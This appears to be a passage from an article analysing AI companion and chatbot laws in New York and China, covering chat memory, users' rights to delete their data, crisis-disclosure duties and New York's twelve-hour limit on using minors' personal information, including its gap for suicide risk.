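The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) gives a more detailed definition. It describes an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or humanlike relationship in three ways. The system retains information from earlier sessions and the user's preferences to personalise the interaction and keep it going. It asks "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct response. It also sustains a dialogue about matters personal to the user. Because the definition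 joins these conditions with "and", memory alone doesn't make a product a companion. A company could apparently keep the memory, remove the unprompted questions and argue that Article 47 no longer applied. Article 47 also excludes systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical help, which could cover some general-purpose assistants.

A chatbot's maker can therefore come under Article 47 partly because the chatbot asks "How have you been?", a question that is tactful among friends. That seems reasonable, since a company may have its chatbot ask this mainly to keep people talking.

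Even so, none of the law's duties concern memory. The Office of Governor Kathy Hochul's *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards* describes a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and notices at the start of a session and every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* gives the maximum penalty as $15,000 a day. A companion that met these duties could still legally remind him of the affair every morning.

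### China's option to delete

China's is the only companion law that gives adults an explicit way to delete what they have said. Its Interim Measures, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants, customer service and similar tools unless these offer that kind of interaction.

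Article 16 requires providers to let users copy and delete their interaction data, including chat history, according to both Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) and the full Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Unlike the GDPR, it doesn't require users to have a ground for deletion. Being able to copy the data also partly solves the problem of regret, if users think to do it before deleting. Providers need the user's clear consent or a legal basis to pass interaction data to third parties, and separate consent or a legal basis to train models on sensitive personal information from the chats.

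The Measures don't specify whether "interaction data" includes a profile that the system has written from the chats, how quickly the provider must delete anything, or what should happen to models that have already learned from the data. On these points a user would have to rely on China's general Personal Information Protection Law, which requires deletion in situations such as withdrawn consent. If deletion is technically difficult, that law instead requires the company to stop all processing except storage and security, so the data may be kept but not used to shape the assistant's replies. Providers must also keep network logs as other laws require, and keep records when they find a major safety risk in their service.

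Deleting a chat also can't undo a disclosure that the provider has already made to someone else. Providers must have users supply necessary details, such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. If a user clearly shows that his life is in danger, for instance by attempting suicide, the provider must intervene and promptly tell the guardian or contact. Someone who has named his wife as his emergency contact may have good reason to consider this before he describes the worst night of the affair.

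The fines are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The authorities can also stop the service, which would worry a large company far more.

### New York's twelve-hour rule for minors

New York's Article 48 comes closest to making a chatbot treat a returning user as a stranger. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*. The New York State Senate's bill *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature for users under 18, including using information about a user's health, well-being or personal matters that the system acquired from the user more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session.

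Without the time limit, a company could keep a single session open for months. If a girl tells a chatbot at two in the morning that her parents are divorcing, it can use this until two in the afternoon if she stays in the same session. After that it can't, unless she tells it again. Another clause prohibits outputs implying that the chatbot has a personal relationship with her, so it shouldn't talk to her like an old friend either.

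The rule applies far beyond companion apps, to any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It exempts internal business tools and narrow products that can't discuss other subjects. An operator must use an approved method to establish that a user is an adult before offering the prohibited features. If an adult hasn't proved his age, his assistant may therefore be unable to use what he told it yesterday.

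Politicians have described the rule as broader than the bill's wording. Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law* quotes Hochul as saying that chatbots would no longer be able "to keep sensitive information" about minors' health. The New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill* refers to the "storing and use" of such data. The bill's prohibition covers only use, so a company could apparently keep the girl's account of the divorce for years, as long as its chatbot never drew on it while talking to her. The bill does require companies to promptly delete the information they collect to check a user's age, with an exception for legal compliance. It also lets the attorney general ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it, but it gives the girl no right to have the conversation erased.

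Someone who wants to be forgotten can weigh what he will lose, but New York's Article 48 applies to a child whether or not she wants it to. If she mentions a penicillin allergy on Monday and asks about antibiotics on Friday, the chatbot can't use the allergy unless she repeats it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, says in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that several of the law's categories are broadly worded or undefined. The phrase "matters personal to the user" could plausibly include the name of the child's dog.

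The most serious problem is suicide risk. If a 16-year-old mentions suicidal thoughts on Sunday and asks about pills in a new session on Thursday, Article 48, read literally, would prevent the chatbot from using what she said on Sunday, even through a note like OpenAI's safety summaries. The clause has no exception for emergencies. Operators might argue that Article 47 still requires them to have a protocol for suicidal users, but they could meet that duty by responding only to what she writes on Thursday, which may contain no sign of danger. The attorney general can make rules to carry out Article 48, but it isn't clear that those rules could add an exception the legislature left out.
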